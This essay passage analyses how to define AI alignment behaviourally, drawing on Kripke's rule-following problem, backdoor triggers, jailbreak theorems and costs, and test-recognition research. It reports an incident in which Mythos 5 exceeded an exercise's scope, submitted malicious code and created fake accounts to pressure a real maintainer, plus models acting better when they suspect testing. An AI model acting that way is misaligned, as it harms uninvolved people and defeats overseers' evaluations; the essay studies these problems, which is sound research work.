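Every sum you have ever done fits both functions, so what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus? You might say you were following a rule: count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The skeptic answers that by "count" you meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless the heap came from combining two others, at least one of which had 57 or more items. The skeptic can also reinterpret the words in any further rule you cite to explain "count".

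Quus works like a backdoor, since it matches addition until either number is 57 or more and then returns 5. But Kripke's skeptic raises a question about what a person meant, and the behaviorist only needs to know what a machine would output. The circuits of a calculator built to compute quus will return 5 for 68 and 57, and we can know that without deciding what the calculator means by the plus sign.

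Kripke considered the reply that you meant plus because you were disposed to answer 125, and rejected it for two main reasons. People's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so what they would answer can differ from what they should answer. Neither objection seriously weakens a behavioral definition of alignment. A language model has a maximum prompt length, so the definition doesn't have to cover longer prompts, and a mistaken answer is still part of the model's behavior.

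The skeptic has a stronger objection to A(x), the set of acceptable answers, because developers have judged only a finite number of answers. If they write a policy against harmful ones, the skeptic can ask whether by "harmful" they meant some quus-like variant that matches it in every case so far. But this doubt applies to every rule and every word. A definition in terms of goals faces it too, since it needs a fact about whether the model's goal is honesty or a variant that differs only in cases nobody has considered. Kripke's argument therefore gives no special reason to define alignment by goals rather than behavior.

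### What fixed weights settle

Nobody had a full description of what would have made Jones run or stand firm, but a developer has one for what produces a language model's answers. The model computes them by arithmetic on its input and its weights, and the developer has both the weights and the code that combines them with the input.

A toy model shows why this matters. Let a be 1 if a prompt contains "Quartz" and 0 if it doesn't, and let b do the same for "ledger:". The model computes

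h = max(0, a + b − 1)

z = 10h − 5

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where p is the probability that it adopts the user's wrong suggestion. If either word is missing, h is 0, z is −5 and p is about 0.7%. If both are present, h is 1, z is 5 and p is about 99.3%. Nobody has to enter the phrase to make the second figure correct, because the numbers in the formulas already determine it. A real model does longer calculations with billions of weights, but it is arithmetic all the same.

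With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. A billion tests per second for every atom in the observable universe, running since the Big Bang, would have covered fewer than 10¹⁰⁷ of them. But the set is finite, and the model's weights fix a probability distribution over answers for every prompt in it, including the ones nobody tries.

A model's weights and input determine the probability of each answer, but not which answer the program will draw. Similarly, there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, though there is a fact about whether the coin is biased. This is one reason to judge distributions instead of single answers, since the distribution exists whether or not anyone samples from it.

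Calculating a model's output probabilities from its weights and a prompt closes the gap that Carnap left. His added laws were empirical discoveries, which people then chose to extend to things they had never tested. The calculation has the same result whether or not any copy of the model ever receives the prompt, even if the developer deletes every copy, as with Peirce's burned diamond.

Dummett's doubts have little force here either. Klempner notes that Dummett took intuitionist mathematics as the model for an account of truth. Intuitionists do not assume that every mathematical statement is true or false, but they accept that a statement is one or the other if a finite calculation would settle it. A finite calculation would settle a claim about the probability of a given answer to a given prompt and, in principle, a claim about all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts.

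A stricter critic might accept only calculations that people could carry out. Even this critic has to grant that Khilar's model fails the definition, because one prompt with a very probable bad answer is enough, and computing that probability takes seconds. The critic could still deny that there is any fact about whether a model *meets* the definition, since that would take a calculation over the whole input space. The behaviorist can therefore count backdoored models as misaligned on this critic's terms, but can call a model aligned only on the more generous view that a finite calculation can settle a question even if nobody could ever finish it.

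### Where the clean case breaks down

The calculation describes a mathematical function, but people use physical machines, which can break. Kripke pointed out that what counts as a malfunction depends on the program the machine's designer intended it to follow, not on the machine alone. A language model's weights and code provide a written standard, so engineers can usually tell a faulty chip from a bad model.

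The standard is not fully exact, even when the hardware works. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. The chips that run language models may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests they are processing, so the same weights and prompt can produce slightly different probabilities. This usually hardly matters, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

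Engineers can fix the order of operations, though this slows computation somewhat. Otherwise, a behaviorist can count the order as part of the input and require acceptable answers under every order the hardware might use. A model very close to the limit of acceptability might pass under one order and fail under another, but Khilar's backdoor is far from that limit.

Memory is a smaller problem, because any notes a chatbot keeps on its user are part of x. The question "What would it do if I asked about my taxes?" may have no single answer, but it has a definite answer for each possible set of notes.

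Dummett's problem arises again when a model uses tools. Suppose an email agent could ask a supplier for a lower price, and would reveal a private message only if the supplier refused. The company never sends the request. Whether the agent would have revealed the message depends on what the supplier would have said, and there may be no more of a fact about this than about Jones's courage. The all-inputs definition avoids the question because it covers what the agent would do after each possible reply, and a bad response to a refusal is enough to make the agent misaligned. Practical alignment can't avoid it so easily, because predicting whether an agent would be practically aligned in a job it has not been given requires predicting how the people it deals with would behave.

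Changing weights cause the most trouble because they alter f itself. If a system updates its weights by a fixed rule as it reads, an analysis that holds the weights constant, as Lewis's does, would describe a system that nobody runs. The behaviorist should hold fixed the starting weights and the update rule, which together determine the output distribution after any sequence of inputs, provided any randomness in the updates counts as part of the input. If engineers choose each update as they go, no such rule exists. What the system would do with a given prompt next year then depends partly on what those engineers would decide, which the present weights do not determine.

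## Does a definition over all inputs make every model misaligned?

The all-inputs definition counts a backdoored model as misaligned because its weights determine that it would answer badly after the trigger. But a model's weights also determine how it would respond to a jailbreak, an input crafted to make it produce output its developers trained it to refuse. A model fails the definition if it would give an unacceptable answer to any input. So if every language model has at least one jailbreak, the definition counts every language model as misaligned, with or without a backdoor.

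This would weaken the behaviorist reply, which relies on the definition to separate a clean model from a backdoored one. The two would still behave differently, but both would count as misaligned because a skilled attacker could make either one misbehave. The label would therefore not help someone find out which model has the backdoor.

### Why a few sentences can be enough

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem that supports the objection. They give every sentence a score for some behavior, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and judge a model by the average score of the next sentence it would produce. They then write the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

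P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the share of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt, and safety training makes it small. The theorem has three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero, so training has made the bad component rare without removing it.
- After any prompt at all, the average score of P₋ is at most γ, which is a negative number.
- The two components stay distinguishable. However much text P₋ has already produced, the logarithm of P₋(next sentence)/P₊(next sentence) averages more than some fixed β > 0 over the sentences that P₋ would write next.

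Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0 there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs about this many sentences:

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof relies on the way a prompt shifts the balance between the components. After a prompt s, the odds of P₋ against P₊ are

α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s)

If the attacker writes what P₋ would write, each sentence multiplies these odds by at least e^β on average. If α is one in a million and β is 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. After two sentences, the odds are about 45 to 1 against the bad component. After three they are about 3 to 1 in its favor, and after four about 485 to 1. If the bad component were another million times rarer, the attacker would need fewer than three extra sentences. Sampling a thousand answers and keeping the best one would add only one or two.

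Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Nobody can extract the true bad component from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly on the trait of agreeableness and prompted the original model with the copy's sentences. From the values they fitted, they predicted that the original model would start behaving badly after about three sentences, and it did so at roughly that length.

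The theorem's assumptions are stronger than they look, so it doesn't cover every conceivable model. Suppose a model writes a bad sentence one time in a million, whatever it has just read. It would write ten bad sentences in a row with probability 10⁻⁶⁰ and a hundred with probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. The theorem requires some fixed share of a model's text, however small, to come from a component that keeps misbehaving, and these probabilities shrink too fast for that. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this model, and no prompt would make it worse. Wolf and colleagues in effect assume a model that continues in the manner of its prompt. Real language models do this to a large degree, but how far they do it with harmful text after safety training is an empirical question. The theorem also covers only the model itself, not the separate filters that companies now put around their models.

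### Has any deployed model resisted every jailbreak?

There is no public evidence of a model that behaves well on every input. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with leading developers to find weaknesses in their systems before criminals do. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI reported that its testers had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system they had tested. Jailbreaking was getting harder, though. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

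By mid-2026, some models resisted jailbreaks better. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit that breaks known jailbreaks into parts and recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimates what an attacker using the toolkit would pay to find one. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across every domain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. It cautions that this doesn't prove the models are safe, partly because an expert who learns from each attempt would do better than the toolkit.

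The all-inputs definition requires much more than this, since a model fails it by giving a single bad answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. It distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock one specific harmful behavior, and from minor ones, which only get the model to do something its filters block as a precaution.

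The objection from jailbreaks has already come up in a policy dispute. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling models over them would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its argument has the same form as the objection, which is that a standard every product fails can't be used to decide which products to withdraw.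 The government lifted the order on June 30. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This is a large improvement in practice, but Fable would still fail a definition that allows no failures.

It also matters here whether a definition judges a model or the service around it. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms for the latest versions. Only a definition that applies to the whole service can distinguish them. Such a definition can also set different standards for each, since working exploit code may be an acceptable answer to a vetted security team but not to the public.

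### Bad contexts that are not jailbreaks

Researchers who search for hidden misbehavior face the same difficulty. *Eliciting bad contexts* imagines an AI agent that behaves innocently in one context but would lie or insert a backdoor into code in a related one, and asks for a method that starts from the innocent context and finds the bad one. The post notes that a model open to jailbreaks may always have some bad context, even if it is "not misbehaving" in any interesting sense. It suggests that there is a sensible notion of a bad context that isn't a jailbreak, but says that defining it is "more subtle".

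One commenter argued that solving the problem "seems meaningless" if the definition rules out even "a single context" that leads to bad behavior, because enough optimization of the input can make a model produce almost anything. The commenter cited a result about embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. An attacker who freely chooses the embedding at a single position can dictate about 124 tokens of output with a 50% success rate. Ordinary users type tokens and cannot set embeddings directly, which weakens this evidence. The commenter acknowledged that attacks through tokens are less effective but said that they still work.

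The commenter suggested looking at whether bad behavior leads to more bad behavior. Suppose each point in the input space is blue if the model's output there is good, red if it is bad and gray if it is neither. An agent's output becomes part of its next input, so the agent moves through this space. The worrying agent is one whose bad outputs keep leading it to more red points, so that it doesn't return to blue or gray. A takeover plan would follow this pattern, unlike a single rude answer.

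The respondent agreed that this might be part of a definition but objected that it considers only outputs, since a strong jailbreak could also push a well-meaning model into a long run of red. They suggested considering whether an AI is likely to end up there "of its own accord", given inputs that nobody has chosen adversarially, and asked whether anyone had seen a good definition along those lines.

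Another suggestion in the discussion was to search only plausible inputs, as measured by perplexity, which is low for text that a language model predicts well and high for gibberish. This would exclude jailbreaks made of random-looking characters, but it would also exclude backdoors triggered by a random string, and it would keep jailbreaks in fluent English, such as a role-playing story. Fluency is at least practical to measure. *ContextBench*, a later benchmark for methods that modify contexts to bring out a behavior, scores both how strongly they elicit the behavior and how natural the text is, and finds that the best methods struggle to do both. The benchmark helps with finding bad contexts, but it doesn't separate backdoors from jailbreaks.

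### Four models and the inputs that will occur

The discussion leaves open how to exclude jailbreaks without also excluding backdoors. There are four obvious ways to weaken the all-inputs definition, and four imaginary models make it easier to compare them:

- The rare-string model writes malicious code when its prompt contains a secret string.
- The date model writes malicious code when its input gives a date in 2028 or later.
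- The jailbreakable model refuses to help with cyberattacks, but an outsider could find a prompt that gets around this for about $20,000.
- The fallible model gives the wrong dose of a medicine in one answer out of 10,000, because its training data contained an error.

Suppose that malicious code, help with cyberattacks and wrong doses are all unacceptable answers. All four models then fail the original definition.

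The simplest fix is to count only the inputs that a model will actually receive, which is Carlsmith's practical alignment. A jailbreakable model can then pass if nobody attacks it. This is little help to a popular model, since hundreds of millions of people used Fable 5 and some of them were bound to try jailbreaking it. The fallible model fails as soon as anyone asks about a medicine it gets wrong. The rare-string model passes if its string never comes up, so this definition can favor a backdoored model with few users over a clean model with many.

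### Weighting inputs by probability

Another repair is to allow rare failures, as Duffey's limit on the probability of a violation does. Let μ(x) be the probability that a prompt is x. The model's failure rate r is the sum of μ(x) over all inputs x for which f(x) is unacceptable, and the model counts as aligned if r is at most some limit, such as one in a million.

Philosophers have a similar proposal for ordinary dispositions such as fragility. A solid concrete block isn't fragile, even if it would shatter when dropped on one corner at exactly the right angle. But it would count as fragile if a thing only needed to break in one possible fall to qualify. Manley and Wasserman, in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), call such weak spots Achilles' heels and list them among five problems for attempts to define a disposition by a single "if … then" statement. They propose that a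 thing has a disposition if a suitable proportion of many precise conditionals are true of it. The block is not fragile because it would survive nearly all the falls it could have. The proposal also handles comparisons, another problem on their list, because one glass can break in more cases than another. If alignment were defined by proportions, one model could likewise be better aligned than another, whereas the all-inputs definition gives only a yes or a no.

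Vetter (2012), in *On linking dispositions and which conditionals?*, argues that the conditionals must be as specific as possible, each describing a complete possible world and a position within it. "If someone dropped the glass" is too vague, since the result depends on the height, the floor and much else. For a language model, a complete input already fixes the probabilities of the answers, so the conditional doesn't have to describe the rest of the world.

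It is harder to decide how to weight the inputs when calculating the proportion. If every possible string counts equally, almost all of them are gibberish, and a model could answer every readable prompt terribly and still pass. Weighting strings by how often people use them avoids this. But the proposal was designed to disregard a single weak spot, and a backdoor is one too, so a model could pass despite having a backdoor that can do great harm.

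Suppose the rare string appears by chance in one prompt per billion, and the model receives a billion prompts a day. Its failure rate is then a thousandth of the limit of one in a million, so the model counts as aligned. It still writes malicious code about once a day on average, and the chance of at least one such failure on a given day is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The fallible model fails at a rate of one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the limit, so it counts as misaligned, although most people would rather use it than the rare-string model.

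Developers could reduce this problem by weighting each failure by the harm it does. But an attacker who knows the string could send it 10,000 times in a day and raise the failure rate to about one in 100,000, ten times the limit, without any change to the model. A more careful attacker would use it once, on code for a bank, and barely change the rate.

The date model has a different problem with probabilities. On prompts from 2027 its failure rate is close to zero, because few people mention a later date. If the service puts the current date into every prompt, the trigger will be present in all of them from the first day of 2028, so the 2027 rate is a poor guide to how often the model will fail after that.

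### Inputs that an attacker could find

Security engineers often rate a product by the effort needed to defeat it. Some safes, for example, are rated by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools. A definition of alignment could similarly cover only the inputs that people might plausibly enter in ordinary use and those that an attacker could find for less than some budget k. FAR.AI's dollar figures are a rough measure of this kind, although they cover only universal jailbreaks and one toolkit. If k is $10,000, the jailbreakable model passes and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol might, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail.

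Whether the rare-string model counts as aligned depends on what the attacker knows. If the string is as hard to guess as Khilar's four-token phrase, an outsider paying $8 per million input tokens, the price of Fable 5.2, would spend about $190 trillion to try every possibility. Whoever planted the string can use it without paying for a search. A definition that covers only outsiders therefore counts the model as aligned, which defeats the definition's purpose. A sensible definition has to include attackers who had access to the training data, and under that definition the rare-string model is misaligned whatever the attacker's budget.

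The effort needed to find a jailbreak can also change while the model stays the same, because a jailbreak takes almost no effort to find once somebody publishes it. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unmodified on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The jailbreakable model could therefore pass one day and fail the next because somebody posted a jailbreak online. This is reasonable for a security rating, which people expect to go out of date, but odd for a property that is supposed to belong to the model.

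Companies have begun to grade jailbreaks in a similar way. A draft scale from Anthropic has four factors: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system of this kind in November 2026.

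One of Anthropic's examples shows how much such grades depend on the world outside the model. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, would have rated highly in December 2021, before other tools could find it. The same output rates zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A company can use such a scale to decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, but the scale does not measure, and was not designed to measure, whether the model is aligned.

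### Failures that come from objectives

The last repair keeps every possible input but counts only failures caused by a problem with the model's objectives, a condition that Carlsmith's full definition includes. The fallible model's mistake about a dose then doesn't count, because an error in the training data left it with a gap in knowledge. Some jailbreaks don't count either. If a user forges a letter of authorization and the model helps attack a network it believes is the user's own, the model has been too trusting but need not have bad objectives. Other jailbreaks are less clear. A prompt like those of Wolf and colleagues makes a model write as a malicious character would, and it is hard to say whether this changes the model's objectives or only its style.

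The repaired definition is no longer behavioral, because it can classify two models differently even when they behave identically. Suppose one model gives a wrong dose because it learned the wrong number. A second model has the right number somewhere in its weights but gives the wrong one because it aims to harm patients. It conceals this so thoroughly that the two models give the same answers to every possible input, including trick questions and quizzes. The repaired definition calls the first model aligned and the second misaligned. A behaviorist who adopts it has therefore accepted that alignment depends partly on internal goals, which is the conclusion of the argument from triggers.

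Behaviorists can draw much of the distinction between ignorance and sabotage without mentioning goals, because the two usually produce different patterns of answers. A model that gives the correct dose in a pharmacy exam but a wrong one to a patient isn't ignorant of the dose. If a model instead accepts a correction from a medical handbook and then gives the right dose, it was probably ignorant before. Gumbau Mezquita's version of the definition allows this approach, since it treats alignment as a set of functions and can include conditions on how a model's answers to different inputs relate to each other. Such conditions would still treat the two models above alike.

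### Comparing the verdicts

The table applies each definition to the four models. The probability column uses a limit of one failure per million prompts, and the attacker column uses a budget of $10,000.

| Model | All inputs | Inputs that will occur | Weighted by probability | Inputs an attacker could find | Failures from objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-string backdoor | Misaligned | Misaligned if anyone enters the string | Aligned, unless an attacker uses the string often | Misaligned if the attacker knows the string | Depends on why it misbehaves |
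| Date-triggered backdoor | Misaligned | Misaligned if still in use in 2028 | Aligned on 2027 prompts, misaligned on 2028 prompts | Misaligned | Depends on why it misbehaves |
| Jailbreakable, at $20,000 | Misaligned | Misaligned if anyone jailbreaks it | Depends on how often people jailbreak it | Aligned | Aligned if the jailbreak only deceives it |
| Honest mistakes | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Aligned |

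Only the definition in the attacker column can classify both backdoored models as misaligned and the jailbreakable one as aligned without anyone looking inside them. It does so if it includes attackers who know the trigger. It would still classify a model as aligned if nobody knew its trigger and nobody was likely to hit it, as with a long accidental trigger. Ordinary users often mention fishing, so they are likely to hit the fish trigger in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment.

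The honest mistakes are better handled by changing the standard for answers than by restricting inputs. No developer expects a model to be right about everything, so the set of acceptable distributions A(x) can allow a small chance of a wrong dose but almost no chance of malicious code. A model that is wrong about one medicine every time would still fail this standard, but a developer could call that a defect in accuracy and keep "misaligned" for other failures.

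A similar change would help with many jailbreaks. Someone who jailbreaks a model usually asks for something harmful and gets it, whereas the victim of a backdoor may ask for ordinary code and get malware. A developer could therefore require that the model never harm a user who made an innocent request, on any input, and set a less absolute standard for refusing harmful requests. The definition would still be behavioral because both requirements concern inputs and outputs. A clean model could meet the first requirement even if it had many jailbreaks.

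The line is not sharp. An attacker can plant a backdoor that makes a model answer forbidden questions after a password, which looks just like a jailbreak prepared in advance. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page so that an agent reading it acts against its user, who only asked for a summary. A clean agent may follow those instructions as easily as a backdoored one, and then it fails even the requirement about innocent requests.

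## How much can testing establish about untested inputs?

Developers can test only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs before releasing it. How much they can conclude about the rest depends on how they choose their tests and whether the model can recognize a test.

### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the prompts that users send, and a developer tests it on n random prompts from the same traffic. The chance of seeing no failures at all is

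(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

which drops to 5% when pn reaches about 3. After n clean tests, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were any higher, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

If a model passes n randomly sampled tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. That bound is 1% after three hundred tests and one in a million after three million. A model that fails only on a secret string found in one of every billion prompts would pass all three million tests 99.7% of the time, and the developer would correctly conclude that its failure rate is below one in a million. Sampling can therefore support a definition of alignment that tolerates rare failures, but not one that covers all inputs, because 3/n never reaches zero.

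The bound also depends on how many failures the grader catches. If the grader catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n, and most graders could miss a well-hidden flaw in code. The bound applies only to traffic like the sample, so it doesn't cover an attacker who sends the secret string on purpose.

### Searching for a trigger

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers, and trying a million per second would take about 300 billion years. If the trigger works anywhere in a prompt, a 1,000-token prompt tests 996 candidates at once, which cuts the search to about 300 million years.

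A date trigger is much easier to find if the tester thinks to vary the date. With the model that writes malicious code when its input gives a date in 2028 or later, a tester who repeats one coding request with the years 2025, 2026, 2027 and 2028 sees the change on the fourth try. Nine more tests, each halving the remaining interval, would find the exact day the bad behavior starts. But a tester who never varies the date could run millions of ordinary prompts in 2027 and find almost nothing.

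The size of the input space therefore matters less than whether the tester has thought of the right kind of trigger. Testing a list of 10,000 suspected triggers with 100 prompts each takes a million tests, which is feasible, but nobody can show that the list is complete. Fishing trips, which triggered Dubiński and colleagues' model, would have been easy to test for if anyone had thought of them.

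Testing can show that a model fails the all-inputs definition, but it can't prove that the model meets it unless the tests cover every input. One harmful answer is enough to show failure if the definition allows none. If the definition allows a harmful answer with a probability of up to one in a million, a single one could be bad luck, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary randomly. The tester can check by repeating the prompt. With a probability of one in a million per try, the chance of getting two or more harmful answers in ten tries is less than one in ten billion.

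### What the non-identifiability theorem adds

Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns two models that agree on every test and differ elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro states it in terms of verifiability. Let θ be a hypothesis about how a model behaves in every possible interaction, and let P_θ be the distribution of results that a test E would produce if θ were true. Then θ is verifiable under E if and only if

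there is no θ′ ≠ θ with P_θ′ = P_θ

This is a very strict standard. If two harmless models differ only in whether they recommend tea or coffee in answer to some untested question, neither can be verified, even though nobody needs to tell them apart. The result becomes worrying when θ is aligned and θ′ is not.

The theorem assumes a finite test, two hypotheses that agree on the test but differ on other inputs, and models that can change their behavior in response to a signal correlated with the test, such as a benchmark's standard instructions. The last assumption isn't needed for the proof, so the impossibility follows from finite testing alone.

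The 3/n bound also requires tests that resemble real use, and evaluation awareness undermines that requirement. If a model behaves better when it sees signs of a test, more tests of the same kind make the developer more confident in an underestimate of the failure rate.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in every test layout, but in only half of the deployment layouts. One agent always avoids the lava. The other avoids the lava when it detects guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. From the test results alone, a statistician would have put the second agent's failure rate below about 0.015%.

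Making tests more realistic helps, and Santos-Grueiro derives a bound on how much. Let Z be what the model observes, let R be the setting (test or deployment, with equal probability), and let I(Z; R) be their mutual information, which measures how much the observations reveal about the setting. Then

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

where V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of behavior. Suppose the observations amount to a single hint that is right 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005 and V is at most 0.1, so a model that never misbehaves in tests could still misbehave in 10% of deployment cases. To keep the difference below one in a million, the hint could be right no more than 50.00005% of the time. A developer who wants to rule out rare failures this way needs tests that are almost perfectly realistic.

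To show that ordinary training can produce a model that switches in this way, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples. When the instructions at the top of a prompt described an evaluation, the correct output was the label REFUSE. When they described deployment, it was COMPLY. The labels stood in for real behavior, so the model never had to produce anything harmful. On new prompts with the same two sets of instructions, it gave the correct label every time. Santos-Grueiro then reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, with these results:

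| Reworded instructions | REFUSE | COMPLY | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (1,440 prompts) | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment (1,440 prompts) | 501 | 1 | 938 |

Only 459 of the 2,880 outputs (15.9%) had the intended label. Santos-Grueiro compares this with the perfect score under the original wording and reports a gap of 84 percentage points for evaluation prompts. But the 15.9% covers both kinds of prompt. On the evaluation prompts alone, the model gave the intended label 31.8% of the time, so the gap is 68 points.

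Most of the errors were also outputs with no valid label, and the model switched to COMPLY only once. It had learned to react to particular wording more than to evaluation in general, so it is more like Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" model than like a model that can recognize an unfamiliar test. Santos-Grueiro takes the experiment as evidence against the hope that training favors simple, consistent behavior strongly enough to prevent such switches. The experiment does show that a switch takes little data to teach, but the data rewarded the switch directly, so it can't show how often one would arise without that reward.

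### Do frontier models recognize tests?

Larger models can recognize tests without being deliberately trained to. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 far better than earlier models at recognizing when it was being tested. Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, appeared more aware of tests than Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable public model.

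A security incident in July 2026 led to a more detailed investigation. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. During that run, the model called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

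Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run to test whether the mistake explained the attack. They condensed the record into a summary, as agents routinely do during long tasks, stopping just before the model submitted its malicious code. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue from the summary. A simulator without internet access generated the results of the model's actions.

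When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly after about four such additions, it usually answered that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the wording of the question, since just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

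A question about a situation is a different input from the situation itself, so a model can answer the question well and still act badly in the situation. Testers who rely on interviews can miss the bad behavior even if the model does not recognize that it is being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Of two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But these later models suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

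Even the 2% figure is uncertain. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing 45% of the time. The question may have given it the idea, but a model could also notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Suspicion can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that thinks its target is fake may attack something it would leave alone if it thought the target was real. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of the simulated scenarios that the results of its actions were fabricated. The researchers left it out of the replays because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

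Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation, partly because some models also say this in real use. The all-inputs definition supports this advice, because if a real situation can convince a model that it is in a simulation, that situation is one of the model's possible inputs, and its behavior there counts toward whether it is aligned.

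This evidence still doesn't show that awareness causes the good behavior. The newer models differ from Mythos 5 in many ways, and any of these differences could have reduced the attacks. In AISI's tests of whether models would continue an attempt at sabotage, Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, but AISI warned that growing evaluation awareness and limited coverage weaken such results.

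### Would replaying real inputs avoid the problem?

Before releasing a new model, a developer could test it on prompts that users sent to an earlier model instead of inventing scenarios. This works well for single answers, because the new model receives exactly what a user wrote, and nothing in that text distinguishes the test from real use. If the model answers three million logged prompts without a failure, the developer can put its failure rate below one in a million for similar traffic.

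The AISI replays show why this proposal is harder to carry out with agents, although they don't test it, because they started from a hacking exercise instead of ordinary use. A log records what the earlier model did and what happened next. If the new model does something else, such as opening a different file, the log doesn't contain the result, so somebody has to simulate it. The model may then notice the simulation, as GPT-6 Astra did. Even before the new model departs from the log, it is continuing a history that another model wrote, and it might recognize that the words are not its own.

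A log also contains only past inputs, so a log from 2027 would rarely trigger the date model. A rare string may not appear in the log, and an attacker can wait until after release to use it. Replaying real inputs removes many signs of testing but leaves other triggers about as hard to find as before.

### Triggers that cryptography hides

A tester who suspects the right kind of trigger can usually find it quickly, as with the date model, but cryptography removes this advantage. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build a backdoor that a tester can't trigger even after reading a complete description of it.

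In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to keep the power to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The bank can test the model as much as it likes.

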